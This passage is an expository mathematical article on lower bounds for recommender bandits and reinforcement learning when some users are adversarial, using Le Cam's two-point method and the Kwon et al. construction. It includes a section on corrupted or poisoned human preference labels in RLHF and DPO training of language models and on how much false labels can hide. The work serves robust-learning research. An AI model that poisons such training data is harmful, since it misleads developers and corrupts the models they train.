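# Lower bounds for learning from adversarial users in bandits and reinforcement learning

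## The setting: many users, some of them adversarial

A recommender system picks items such as films, articles or products to show users, and learns from their responses which choices work. When users share tastes, as they often do, what the system learns from one also applies to the others, so a large platform can find good recommendations after very few responses from each person. Learning across users also lets anyone who controls enough accounts change what everyone else sees by sending false responses. *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) lists some motives: a seller may want more exposure for its products or to thwart a competitor's advertising campaign, and an ad publisher may want to raise its revenue at the advertisers' expense.

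The mathematical question is how many responses the system needs from each user to serve the honest majority well. A lower bound is a proof that no method can succeed with fewer, however many users the system has. These bounds use terms from bandit and reinforcement learning theory.

### Bandits, policies and regret

In each round of a bandit problem, a learner picks one of A actions and receives a random reward whose distribution depends on the action. It doesn't see what reward the other actions would have given. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses a news site as a running example. The action is the headline shown to a visitor, and the reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. The site has to try headlines it knows little about, because a headline it never shows might be the best.

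In a contextual bandit, the learner sees one of S contexts before it acts. On the news site, the context could be the visitor's city, and a headline that does well in Lisbon may do badly in Oslo. The learner looks for a policy, a rule that assigns an action (or a probability for each action) to every context, such as "football in Lisbon, skiing in Oslo". The value of a policy is its expected reward, averaged over the contexts in which users arrive. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best possible. If the best policy has a value of 0.50 clicks per visit, a policy with a value of 0.46 is 0.05-optimal but not 0.01-optimal. Because the data are random, even a good learner can be unlucky, so the learner is only required to return an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the allowed failure probability.

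Regret, another measure of success, is the reward that the learner loses over all T rounds compared with always taking the best action. If μ* is the mean reward of the best action and μ(aₜ) is that of the action taken in round t, regret is T·μ* minus the sum of μ(aₜ) over all rounds. For example, a site that shows its best headline, with a click rate of 0.5, in 70 of 100 rounds and one with a rate of 0.4 in the other 30 has a regret of 3 clicks. Regret includes the reward lost while experimenting, whereas ε-optimality depends only on the final policy.

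In a Markov decision process, the learner's action in each state influences both the reward and the next state, whereas in a contextual bandit the next context does not depend on the learner's actions. In a language course, for example, the state could be the student's level. A hard exercise may earn a poor rating today and still be the right choice, because it moves the student to a level where later ratings are higher. A policy here assigns actions to states, and its value is the total reward over many steps. Reinforcement learning is the study of how to find good policies in such processes from experience.

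### The common model and the adversary's powers

Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2022), in *Coordinated Attacks against Contextual Bandits*, state the basic model for contextual bandits. There are L users, each with a fixed identity that the learner can see, like an account number. Honest users share one context distribution and, for each action a in context s, one reward distribution with mean μ(s, a). A fraction α < 1/2 of the users is adversarial. The learner does not know which users are adversarial, and it starts with no information about the honest users' rewards. It may or may not know α. A lower bound for a given α applies to every algorithm, including those given the correct value of α.

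In each round, an outside process selects a user. The user shows a context, the learner picks an action, and the user returns a reward. Kwon and colleagues restrict the arrivals only by requiring that, once L rounds have passed, the most frequent user has interacted with the system at most a constant factor more often than the least frequent one. The constant multiplies all their results because the learner has to wait for the least frequent user, and they set it to 1 for simplicity. Each user then has n = T/L interactions after T rounds.

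Adversarial users can show any context and return any reward. They know the learner's algorithm, the honest users' true reward distributions and everything that has happened so far, and they can coordinate with one another. In their slides on the work, Kwon and colleagues describe them as fake profiles, but the term covers any user whose rewards do not come from the common distribution, including a real person with unusual tastes.

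Adversarial users cannot alter an honest user's rewards or pass off a false reward as coming from another account. In an older line of work on corrupted bandits, by contrast, an adversary with a limited budget may change the reward in any round. Kwon and colleagues point out that little can be done in that older setting once the budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Adversarial users do corrupt a proportional share, about αT of the T rewards, but learning remains possible because the false rewards are confined to a minority of accounts and the learner can see which account each reward came from. The fraction α must be below one half because, if adversaries were as numerous as honest users, they could imitate a complete rival population with opposite tastes, and the learner could not tell from the data which population to serve.

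### Why interactions per user matter

Suppose honest users click on headline X with probability 0.50 and on headline Y with probability 0.45. One user in ten is adversarial and always clicks on Y but never on X. A site that pools all clicks will measure a rate of 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45 for X and 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.505 for Y, so it will wrongly choose Y. Having more users does not help if one in ten is still adversarial, because the measured rates converge to these wrong values.

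More responses from each user do help. One click from an honest user looks the same as one click from a liar, but after several hundred responses, each honest user's click rate for X is close to 0.50. Adversarial users then have to choose between rates that stand out from the majority's and rates so close to the truth that they do little damage. This benefit depends on the number of responses per user, n, and not just on the total number of interactions, nL, since a site can reach the same total with many users giving few responses each or few users giving many. In practice, n is also harder to raise than the number of users, because a platform can often recruit more users but cannot easily get more responses from each.

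In the example, the gap between the headlines (0.05) is smaller than the corrupted fraction (0.1), which is the regime of interest. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, adversaries can shift a pooled average by at most α, so a learner can ignore them if an error somewhat above α is acceptable. Kwon and colleagues therefore treat only the case ε < α.

### Two baselines

Any answer for contextual bandits must lie between two numbers. The average of m independent rewards with bounded variance typically differs from their mean by about 1/√m, so learning one mean to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rewards. ("On the order of" leaves out constant factors; O(·) denotes an upper limit of this kind and Ω(·) a lower one.) With S contexts and A actions, there are SA means to learn.

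A learner that treats each user separately has to collect all of this from that user, which takes on the order of SA/ε² interactions. Adversarial users can't affect an honest user's policy, because it depends only on that user's own rewards. If all L users are honest and the learner pools their data, the same total is divided among them, so on the order of SA/(Lε²) interactions with each user suffice. Kwon and colleagues give both figures in their slides and call the factor of 1/L between them the collaboration gain.

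If S = A = 10, ε = 0.1 and L = 10,000, and we ignore constants, learning from one user alone takes 10 × 10 / 0.01 = 10,000 interactions, or almost three years at ten visits a day. If 10,000 honest users pool their data, each needs only one interaction. With a million honest users, the formula gives 0.01 interactions per user, so one response from every hundredth user would be enough.

In this example, adversarial users put the learner somewhere between 1 and 10,000, but no longer at the lower end. Kwon and colleagues prove that no algorithm keeps the full L-fold gain once a constant fraction of users is adversarial. Proving such a statement requires showing that the data do not contain enough information, whatever the learner does with them.

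### Telling two worlds apart

The standard tool measures how well anyone could distinguish two possible worlds from the data. Suppose a coin is fair in one world and lands heads with probability 0.6 in the other. Someone flips the coin n times and must decide which world they are in.

The total variation distance TV(P, Q) between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. For one flip of the two coins, it is 0.1, the difference in the probability of heads.

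This distance limits every test directly. Consider any rule that looks at the data and names a world, and let E be the event that it names the biased coin. The rule errs in the fair world with probability P(E) and in the biased world with probability 1 − Q(E). The two errors add up to 1 − (Q(E) − P(E)), which is at least 1 − TV(P, Q), so the larger of them is at least half of that:

worst-case error ≥ ½ (1 − TV(P, Q)).

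*Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) gives a more general form of the inequality, where P and Q may be mixtures of several distributions. The adversarial setting requires this form because a user who is honest with probability 1 − α and adversarial otherwise generates data from such a mixture.

For n flips the total variation distance is awkward to compute. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is easier. It is defined as

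KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x)/Q(x) ),

with the sum over all outcomes x. In words, it is the average, over data from P, of the logarithm of how much more probable the data are under P than under Q. It is never negative and is zero only when P and Q are equal. It is not symmetric, though for similar distributions the difference is slight: from the fair coin to the biased one it is 0.0204, and in the other direction 0.0201. Its great convenience is that it adds up over independent observations, so n flips have a divergence of 0.0204n.

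Pinsker's inequality leads back from this divergence to total variation. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) writes it as

TV(P, Q) ≤ √( KL(P‖Q)/2 ).

For the two coins, the right-hand side is √(0.0102n), or about 0.1√n. More generally, it is about ε√n when the biased coin lands heads with probability ½ + ε for a small ε. After 25 flips the distance is at most 0.51, so every rule errs with probability at least 0.24 in one of the two worlds. A rule that is right 99 percent of the time in both worlds requires a distance of at least 0.98, which takes at least 95 flips. Slivkins works through the same example and also finds that the required number of flips grows as 1/ε², with a looser constant.

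A normal approximation suggests that somewhat more than 500 flips are necessary and sufficient, well above the lower bound of 95. Part of the gap comes from Pinsker's inequality, which gives no information once the divergence reaches 2, because its bound on total variation is then at least 1 and total variation never exceeds 1. The bound from the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)), stays below 1 for every finite divergence and raises the minimum to 159 flips. People proving lower bounds usually accept such losses in the constant because they want to know how the required number of samples grows as ε shrinks.

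### The two-point method

The two-point method, which goes back to the statistician Lucien Le Cam, uses a limit on tests to prove a limit on learning. To apply it, one finds two worlds that have different correct answers but produce nearly the same data. In *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026), the quantity to be estimated differs by more than 2ε between the two worlds, so no single estimate can be within ε of both values. An estimator accurate to within ε in both worlds would therefore give a test of which world produced the data, and the total variation bound rules out such a test.

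The argument also applies to policies. Suppose a site has one headline with a known click rate of 0.55 and a new one whose rate is either 0.5 or 0.6. Choosing the wrong headline loses an average of 0.05 clicks per visit in either case. A policy that comes within 0.02 of the best must show the new headline at least 60 percent of the time if its rate is 0.6, and at most 40 percent of the time if its rate is 0.5. We can therefore tell which rate is correct from how often the policy shows the new headline. A learner that reliably finds such a policy has solved the two-coin problem, so it needs at least as many trials of the new headline as that problem requires.

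Having many users also makes the proof harder, because divergence adds up over users just as it does over flips. Even a tiny difference between the two worlds in the distribution of one user's data becomes detectable when L is large enough. A lower bound that holds for every L therefore needs adversaries whose false rewards cancel this difference completely.

### What a lower bound asserts

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) explains why lower bounds are harder to prove than upper bounds. One can prove that a certain amount of data is enough to solve a problem by analysing a single method, but proving that it is not enough requires an argument that covers every possible method, including those nobody has invented yet and those too slow to run in practice.

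A typical lower-bound theorem in Slivkins has the form "for every algorithm, there is a problem instance on which its regret is at least a given amount." The hard instance may differ from one algorithm to another, and an algorithm can still do well on other instances. For example, a learner that always plays action 1 has zero regret wherever action 1 is best. In the setting with adversarial users, an instance consists of the honest users' reward distributions and the adversaries' strategy. A lower bound of n interactions per user means that any algorithm that uses fewer will fail for some combination of the two. The same algorithm may need much less data against less effective attackers, or when the best action is much better than the others.

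## Grouping rewards by user: the limit for estimating one reward

The simplest version of the problem has one context and one action. The reward is 0 or 1, and the learner must estimate the probability p that an honest user returns a 1. On the news site, p is the rate at which honest users click a single headline. The learner has nothing to choose, so false rewards and chance are the only sources of error.

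### Rewards without identities

Suppose the site records clicks but not who made them. If adversarial users click with probability q, the recorded click rate is

m = (1 − α)p + αq.

With enough data, the learner can estimate m as precisely as it likes, but it can learn nothing more from the recorded clicks because m determines their whole distribution. Adversaries can choose any q from 0 to 1, so the same m is consistent with every p between (m − α)/(1 − α) and m/(1 − α), a range of length α/(1 − α).

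With α = 0.1 and m = 0.5, this range runs from 0.444 to 0.556. At the low end, honest users click 44.4 percent of the time and adversaries always click. At the high end, honest users click 55.6 percent of the time and adversaries never click. The site records a 50 percent click rate in both cases, so any estimate is off by at least 0.056 in one of them. In general, the worst-case error is at least α/(2(1 − α)), however much data the site collects. A learner that knows α can keep the error to this level, apart from chance variation, by taking the midpoint of the range. The best possible error for anonymous rewards is therefore on the order of α.

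Jain and Orlitsky (2020), in *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches*, prove a lower bound of the same order with an even simpler pair of worlds. Honest users never click in the first world and click with probability α in the second. Adversaries always click in the first world, which raises the recorded click rate to α, and behave like honest users in the second. Any estimate misses one of the two honest click rates by at least α/2.

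Account numbers do not help if each user interacts only once, because each group then contains a single reward. Chen, Li and Moitra (2019) write in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* that an error of order α is well understood to be unavoidable in that case.

### Corrupted rounds in bandits

The same obstacle arises in bandits with a corruption budget. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) introduced the model. In *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019), the adversary sees the rewards of all A actions in each round and may change them before the learner picks one. The largest change to any single reward in that round counts towards the budget C. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a budget of C is enough to replace all the rewards in C rounds.

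Gupta and colleagues note that regret of at least order C is unavoidable against such an adversary. Suppose there are two actions, one with a reward of 1 in every round and the other with a reward of 0, and the adversary sets both observed rewards to 0 during the first C rounds. The learner then sees the same rewards whichever action is better, so its choices in these rounds cannot depend on which one it is. In at least one of the two cases, it picks the worse action in at least half of these rounds on average, so its expected regret is at least C/2.

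Learners that are quick on clean data have another weakness. Suppose the better of two actions has a mean reward Δ higher than the other. A learner whose regret grows only with log T on clean data can try the worse action no more than about log(T)/Δ² times, so there must be a long period in which it tries that action only a few times. In the lower-bound proof of *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, the adversary corrupts every round before this period. This makes the better action look like the worse one, and the learner avoids it for a long time.

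The algorithm of Gupta and colleagues comes close to the limit, with regret at most of order AC plus, up to logarithmic factors, the usual regret of learning from clean rewards. It never discards an action for good, and it bases its choices in each phase only on data from the phase before, so the effect of an early burst of false rewards fades. With 10 actions and a million rounds, the hardest clean problems have regret of order √(AT), or about 3,200, and corruption adds little to this while C is below √(T/A), or about 316. An adversary that can rewrite a tenth of all rounds has a budget of 100,000, far above that threshold.

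Kapoor, Patel and Kar (2019), in *Corruption-Tolerant Bandit Learning*, study a closely related model in which the adversary gets to corrupt each round independently with probability η. Mitra, Adibi and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative Linear Bandits with Adversarial Agents*, report that they proved regret is at least of order ηT. The click rates from the earlier example show why. If η = 0.1 and two headlines have true rates of 0.444 and 0.556, the adversary can make both look like 0.5 forever. The site cannot tell which is better, so for one of the two possible orders it shows the worse headline at least half the time, losing 0.111 clicks on average each time it does. That is about 56,000 clicks over a million rounds. *CRIMED* (2023) proves lower and upper bounds on regret for a variant in which the learner knows the corruption probability but a false observation can be arbitrarily large.

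In both models, an adversary that corrupts a fixed share of the rounds forces the learner to lose a fixed share of the reward. Mitra and colleagues contrast this with a team of agents that share data through a server. If fewer than half of the agents are adversarial, the honest ones can achieve regret that grows more slowly than T, even if the adversaries send false data of any size in every round. As with adversarial users, the false data come only from a minority of sources.

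### When adversaries can make two worlds identical

How much the learner gains from grouping rewards by user depends on how well an adversarial user can disguise all its rewards, which together are called a batch. Let P be the distribution of an honest user's batch in one world and Q its distribution in another. A randomly chosen user is honest with probability 1 − α, so in the first world the user's batch follows the contamination mixture (1 − α)P + αN, where N is the distribution the adversaries choose. With unlimited users, the learner can determine this mixture exactly but can learn nothing more.

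Adversaries therefore defeat every learner if they can find a distribution N_P for the first world and N_Q for the second such that

(1 − α)P + αN_P = (1 − α)Q + αN_Q.

They can do so exactly when

TV(P, Q) ≤ α/(1 − α).

To see that the condition is necessary, suppose the two mixtures are equal and take any event E. Rearranging the equation gives

(1 − α)(P(E) − Q(E)) = α(N_Q(E) − N_P(E)) ≤ α,

because two probabilities never differ by more than 1. So P(E) − Q(E) is at most α/(1 − α) for every event, and the total variation distance is the largest of these differences.

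For the other direction we have to write down the adversaries' distributions. Let D = TV(P, Q), and for each possible batch x let M(x) be the larger of P(x) and Q(x). Summed over all batches, M comes to 1 + D: the part that Q contributes sums to 1, and the excess of P over Q, where P is larger, sums to D. Dividing by this total turns M into a probability distribution, R = M/(1 + D), which will be the common mixture. The adversaries' distributions have to make up the difference:

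N_P = (R − (1 − α)P)/α and N_Q = (R − (1 − α)Q)/α.

Both sum to 1, since (1 − (1 − α))/α = 1. Neither is ever negative if D ≤ α/(1 − α), because then 1 + D ≤ 1/(1 − α), so R is at least (1 − α)M. M is at least as large as P and Q everywhere, so R is at least (1 − α)P and at least (1 − α)Q. The construction comes from *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017), which uses it for distances up to α, but the same steps work up to α/(1 − α).

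At the largest distance the adversaries can hide, D = α/(1 − α), their distribution in the first world simplifies to N_P = (M − P)/D. They return only batches that are more probable under Q than under P, in proportion to the difference between the two probabilities. In effect, they imitate the kinds of users who are more common in the second world.

With one reward per user, this recipe reproduces the earlier example. The rates 0.444 and 0.556 differ by 0.111, which is 0.1/0.9, and the adversaries always click in one world and never click in the other. With three rewards per user, a site with enough users can distinguish the two worlds if the adversaries behave the same way. The pooled click rate is still 0.5 in both, but 17.9 percent of users click all three times in the world with always-clicking adversaries, compared with 15.4 percent in the other.

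With three rewards from each user, adversaries can stay hidden only if the two honest rates are closer together, at 0.463 and 0.537. When the honest rate is the lower one, about half of the adversaries click three times and the rest click twice. The error they can force falls from 0.056 to 0.037.

### The error floor for n rewards per user

For larger n, Pinsker's inequality gives a simple formula. Let the honest click rate be ½ − ε in one world and ½ + ε in the other, so that every estimate is off by at least ε in one of them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence for a single reward is

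2ε ln((1 + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε)) ≈ 8ε²,

and for n independent rewards it is n times as large. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the two batch distributions is at most √(8ε²n/2) = 2ε√n, up to a negligible correction for small ε. The adversaries can make the mixtures identical whenever this is at most α/(1 − α), which means whenever

ε ≤ α/(2(1 − α)√n).

Qiao and Valiant use a somewhat looser estimate of the divergence. Their theorem rules out any algorithm that, with probability greater than ½, estimates p to within less than α/(2√(2n)). (They state it for the sum of the errors in both outcomes, which is twice the error in p, and they add a term for honest users who differ slightly from one another.)

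The lower bound on the error shrinks as 1/√n because honest users' averages typically lie within about 1/√n of the true rate, and adversaries have to stay in the same range to avoid standing out. Each adversary's average can then be off by about 1/√n, and together they can move the overall average by about α/√n.

The bound holds even with infinitely many users and unlimited computing power, because the proof depends only on the mixtures, not on how the learner processes its data. The adversaries need few of the powers the model allows them. Each one draws a batch from N_P without looking at the history or coordinating with anyone else, and needs to know only the honest click rate and which rival rate to imitate.

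The proof makes each user adversarial independently with probability α, so the number of adversaries varies around αL and sometimes exceeds this limit. With many users, the variation is small compared with αL, so a slightly lower probability almost always keeps the number within the limit.

### How many rewards each user must give

Solving the condition for n shows how many rewards per user leave the two worlds indistinguishable:

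n ≤ α²/(4(1 − α)²ε²).

To reach an error of ε, a learner therefore needs on the order of α²/ε² rewards from each user. For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is 30.9, so with 30 or fewer rewards per user, the site cannot distinguish a click rate of 0.49 from one of 0.51, however many users visit.

Pinsker's inequality also understates the true limit here. The exact total variation distance stays below 0.1111 up to n = 48 and reaches 0.1119 at n = 49. Adversaries can therefore hide the difference for up to 48 rewards per user, but at 49 no choice of false rewards makes the two mixtures equal.

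Without pooling, each user needs 1/ε² = 10,000 rewards. If L honest users pool their rewards, each needs 1/(Lε²). With adversaries, the requirement per user is α²/ε² = 100, leaving out constants, which is much lower than without pooling but does not shrink as L grows. Recruiting more users therefore reduces what each has to contribute only up to about L = 1/α², or 100 users in this example, where 1/(Lε²) equals α²/ε². A site with 10,000 users would need about one reward from each if all were honest, but it needs at least 49 from each if a tenth of them are adversarial.

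### Estimators that nearly reach the floor

Qiao and Valiant also give an algorithm with an error of order α/√n, so the lower bound for this task cannot be raised by more than a constant factor. They first prove a converse to the Pinsker step, which says that if two click rates differ by γ, and γ is small compared with 1/√n, then the distributions of n rewards are at least γ√n/15 apart. Adversaries therefore cannot make batches from two click rates look the same if the rates differ by much more than α/√n. The algorithm counts each user's clicks, computes the share of users with each count, and looks for a click rate that would produce shares within a total variation distance of about 2α of those observed.

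Its error is at most about 60α/√n when there are on the order of n/α² users. The proof requires α to be below 1/900. Simple pooling achieves an error of α, so the guarantee is an improvement only when n exceeds 3,600. The result settles how the error depends on α and n, but it gives no useful guarantee for a site with a few dozen responses per user.

This algorithm runs quickly when a reward has two values, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of possible values, which is large for data such as the next word a phone user types. In 2019, Chen, Li and Moitra found polynomial-time estimators whose error approaches the lower bound, and Jain and Orlitsky independently reached an error of order (α/√n)·√log(1/α) in polynomial time. Chen, Li and Moitra, in *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020), and Jain and Orlitsky then obtained the same error with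 much less data for structured distributions, such as those with a single peak. The extra factor √log(1/α) is modest, about 1.5 for α = 0.1 and 2.6 for α = 0.001. Chen, Li and Moitra (2020) think it plausible that no polynomial-time algorithm can avoid it.

### Corrupted labels in human preference data

Developers of language models collect similar data when they ask people which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use these labels to fit a reward model and then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. The annotators correspond to the users, and a developer that stores their identities can group the labels by annotator. Most recent theory on false labels does not use this grouping.

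*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) covers both RLHF and DPO. Its adversary sees all the labels and can change up to a fraction α of them. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) also lets the adversary change a fraction α of the samples, but each sample contains the preferences of several agents. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026), the learner keeps requesting labels while it trains, and the adversary can flip at most C of them. The learner gets one comparison per episode, so it cannot expose a false label by asking again. All three models limit the number of corrupted labels or samples without tying them to particular annotators.

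The limits are therefore the same as for anonymous rewards. Nika and colleagues report that the best possible guarantees in related problems with a fixed dataset are proportional to α if the data cover every direction in which the reward can vary. With weaker coverage, existing methods achieve an error of order √α, so one false label in a hundred (α = 0.01) can contribute an error on the order of 0.1 instead of 0.01. More labels do not remove this part of the error. Ni and Lai prove an upper bound on regret that includes a penalty proportional to C, as in the bandit results. If the adversary flips a constant share of the labels, this penalty grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

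To protect annotators' privacy, a system may flip each label at random with some probability f below one half. Zhou and colleagues find that corruption does more harm if it happens after these flips than before. When estimating a single rate, this is because the flips turn an honest rate p into f + (1 − 2f)p, which multiplies the difference between two honest rates by 1 − 2f. An adversary that acts after the flips can then hide a difference of α/((1 − α)(1 − 2f)), which for f = ¼ is twice the amount without flips. If the adversary acts first, the flips weaken the false labels as much as the honest ones, and it can still hide a difference of only α/(1 − α).

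A guarantee that holds when a fraction α of the labels is corrupted also holds when a fraction α of the annotators is adversarial, as long as those annotators supply at most a fraction α of the labels. The lower bounds for corrupted labels do not carry over to corrupted annotators, because they assume that false labels can appear anywhere in the data.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two answers, all honest annotators share the same rate, and one annotator in ten is adversarial. If the labels are anonymous, an error of 0.056 may remain however many labels the developer collects. If each annotator judges 100 pairs and the developer groups the labels by annotator, the unavoidable error falls to about 0.007. Some error remains because the adversaries can still hide the difference between rates of 0.493 and 0.507.

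## Two actions: hiding the better one

Kwon and colleagues show that choosing the better of two headlines is not much easier than estimating a single click rate, even though the site has more freedom. It can show one headline to half of its users and the other to the rest, drop a headline after a bad week, or return to users whose answers looked odd. It also needs to learn only which headline is better, not the exact rate of either. The paper's lower bound for two actions has the same form as the bound for estimating one rate, α²/ε², but divided by the logarithm of the number of users.

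### A fair world and a biased world

There is one context, and every reward is 0 or 1. In the fair world, all users return fair coin flips for both actions. In the biased world, one action, a*, is better. Kwon and colleagues pick a* at random and hide it from the learner. Honest users return a 1 with probability ½ + ε for a* and ½ for the other action, so ε is the gap between the actions.

Each user in the biased world is adversarial with probability α. Adversarial users behave honestly on the worse action. For the better action, a*, each has a list of n zeros and ones, drawn before the learner starts, and returns the next entry whenever the learner picks a*. If the lists are drawn from the right distribution, all the users' rewards for a* taken together will look like fair coin flips, and a* will look just like the worse action.

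Let F be the distribution of n fair coin flips, H that of n honest rewards for a*, and N that of the adversaries' lists. The adversaries want

(1 − α)H + αN = F.

To bring the pooled click rate to exactly ½, the adversarial users have to click with probability ½ − ε(1 − α)/α, which is ½ − 9ε for α = 0.1. If they each flipped a coin with this bias, the users' click totals would still vary a little more than those of fair coins. The adversarial users' lists of rewards therefore have to make the whole distribution of reward sequences match that of fair coins.

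### Subtracting the honest part

Solving the equation for N gives

N = (F − (1 − α)H)/α.

This takes the sequences that the population should produce, subtracts those that honest users already produce, and assigns the rest to the adversaries. The result always sums to 1, but it may contain negative numbers, which cannot be probabilities. This happens even with two rewards per user, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05. The table gives percentages of all users.

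| Clicks on a* | Fair coins | From honest users | Left for adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 18.2 | 6.8 |
| One | 50.0 | 44.6 | 5.4 |
| Two | 25.0 | 27.2 | −2.2 |

Honest users alone produce more double clicks than fair coins would. Adversaries can add sequences to the population but cannot remove any, so they cannot correct this excess. Their best option is never to click twice. They leave out the last row and scale the other two down from a total of 12.2 percent to 10 percent, because only a tenth of the users are adversarial. Double clicks then come from 27.2 percent of users instead of 25 percent. Among 10,000 users, that is 2,722 instead of 2,500, about five standard deviations more, so the site would detect the excess.

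Kwon and colleagues use the same two steps, cutting and rescaling, for long sequences and a much smaller ε. The excess remains only on sequences so rare that no user is likely to produce one.

### Cutting off the extreme sequences

Call the number of ones in a sequence minus the number of zeros its surplus, t. A sequence with surplus t is more probable under H than under F by the factor

H/F = (1 − 4ε²)^((n − t)/2) · (1 + 2ε)^t.

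The difference F − (1 − α)H is negative when this factor exceeds 1/(1 − α), which happens only if t is large. Since 1 − 4ε² is below 1, the factor is at most (1 + 2ε)^t, which is at most e^(2εt).

For α = 0.1, ε = 10⁻⁵ and n = 72,000, the difference turns negative at a surplus of about 5,270, or roughly 38,600 clicks out of 72,000. A fair coin's surplus has a standard deviation of √n, here about 268, so this is almost 20 standard deviations above the mean. Honest users reach such a surplus hardly more often than a fair coin does, because their bias raises the average surplus by only 2εn, or about 1.4.

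Kwon and colleagues place the cut a little lower, at a surplus of

t = 4√(n log L),

where log is the natural logarithm. For a million users, this is about 4,000. Adversaries never return a sequence beyond the cut. Below it, they use the formula for N, divided by a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

The cut must meet two requirements. First, it must be low enough that N is non-negative everywhere below it. If n ≤ 0.01α²/(ε² log L), then ε√(n log L) is at most 0.1α, so 2εt is at most 0.8α at the cut. H/F is then at most e^(0.8α), which is less than 1/(1 − α), as required.

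The cut must also be high enough that sequences beyond it are rare. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent bounded variables strays from its mean, the surplus of n fair flips exceeds t with probability at most exp(−t²/(2n)). At the cut, this bound equals exp(−8 log L), or L⁻⁸. For honest users, the probability is larger by at most a factor of e^(0.8α). The rescaling constant also stays close to 1, differing by at most roughly the probability beyond the cut divided by α. Kwon and colleagues assume that α is at least 1/L, so this difference is at most about L⁻⁷.

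Their lemma therefore says that if

n ≤ 0.01α²/(ε² log L),

there is a distribution N for which (1 − α)H + αN is within a total variation distance of L⁻⁴ of F. The distances for independent users add up at most, so over all L users the distance is at most L · L⁻⁴ = L⁻³. With a million users, that is 10⁻¹⁸.

### Where log L comes from

The logarithm in the bound comes from the cut. A typical surplus is about √n, but the largest among L users is about √(2n log L), and the adversaries must hide that one too. Non-negativity allows surpluses up to about α/(2ε), so √(n log L) must be at most of order α/ε. This means n can be at most of order α²/(ε² log L).

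Without a cut, the adversaries would have to match even a sequence of n ones. That requires (1 + 2ε)^n ≤ 1/(1 − α), so n can be at most about α/(2ε). For α = 0.1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, an exact match is possible up to n = 5,268. If the match only has to be approximate, the limit rises to 72,000 for a million users and scales as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

This bound does not hold for every L. It shrinks slowly as users join, halving to about 36,000 when their number goes from a million to a trillion. Kwon and colleagues assume that L is at most a fixed power of 1/ε. The factor log L is then at most a constant times log(1/ε), and the bound stays of order α²/ε² apart from this logarithm. With unlimited users and n above 5,268, the site could eventually use the extreme sequences to tell the two worlds apart. At n = 72,000, however, a user with fair-coin rewards has a surplus above 5,270 with probability less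 than 10⁻⁸³, so no real site will have enough users to see such a surplus.

### Why choosing actions adaptively does not help

The lemma compares complete sequences of n rewards, but the learner chooses its next action after each reward. For instance, it might show a headline more often to users who have just clicked on it.

Before the learner starts, we write all of each user's rewards on two tapes, one per action. The t-th time the learner picks an action for a user, it reads the t-th entry on that user's tape for the action. Slivkins uses the same device for ordinary bandits and calls it a rewards table. Fixing the rewards in advance does not change the problem, because an honest user's rewards for an action are independent draws and the adversaries in this construction already use prepared lists.

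The learner's choices determine how far it reads on each tape, but not what the tape contains. In the fair world, every tape contains fair coin flips. In the biased world, the tapes for the worse action also contain fair coin flips, including those of adversarial users, while the tape for a* follows the mixture (1 − α)H + αN. Comparing a user's behaviour on the two actions does not expose the adversaries either, because each user's two tapes are independent.

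A learner that interacts with each user at most n times reads only the first n entries of any tape. Its observations and the policy it returns therefore depend only on those entries, the order in which users arrive and its own random choices. Processing data in this way cannot increase the total variation distance between the two worlds. That distance is only L⁻³ even for a learner that can read the first n entries of all the tapes, so it is no larger for an actual learner, which sees fewer entries.

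The adversaries need as few powers here as in the estimation problem. Each adversary only needs to know which action is better and by how much, and to count how often the learner has picked it.

### From a good learner to an impossible test

Suppose an algorithm with at most n interactions per user returns, with probability at least ⅔, a policy within ε/3 of the best. In the biased world, a policy that picks a* with probability w loses ε(1 − w) per interaction. A policy within ε/3 of the best must therefore have w ≥ ⅔, so a* is its most probable action.

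Kwon and colleagues use such an algorithm to test which world produced the data. They run it and guess the biased world if the most probable action in its policy is a*, and the fair world otherwise. The test requires a*, which the algorithm is not given. This is legitimate because the two worlds are nearly indistinguishable even to someone who knows a*. In the fair world, a* is a randomly chosen label with no effect on the rewards, and the lemma holds whichever action has that label.

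In the fair world, the algorithm's choice has nothing to do with a*, so it picks the other action half the time and the test is right with probability ½. In the biased world, the test is right with probability at least ⅔. If both worlds are equally likely, it is right with probability at least

½ · ½ + ½ · ⅔ = 7/12,

or about 58 percent. But no test can be right with probability above ½ + ½L⁻³, because the total variation distance is at most L⁻³. With α below 1/6, as Kwon and colleagues assume, and at least 1/L, there are more than six users, so this limit is below 50.3 percent. The two figures contradict each other, so no such algorithm exists.

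The argument proves more than the contradiction needs. The algorithm picks a* with probability ½ in the fair world, so in the biased world it picks a* with probability at most ½ + L⁻³. With n or fewer interactions per user, it is practically no better than guessing at random.

The number of adversaries is again random, so Kwon and colleagues say that the corrupted fraction is at most 2α with high probability. With a million users, lowering α from 0.1 to 0.099 in the construction almost always keeps that fraction from exceeding 0.1, and it reduces the bound by only 2 percent.

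### The bound in numbers

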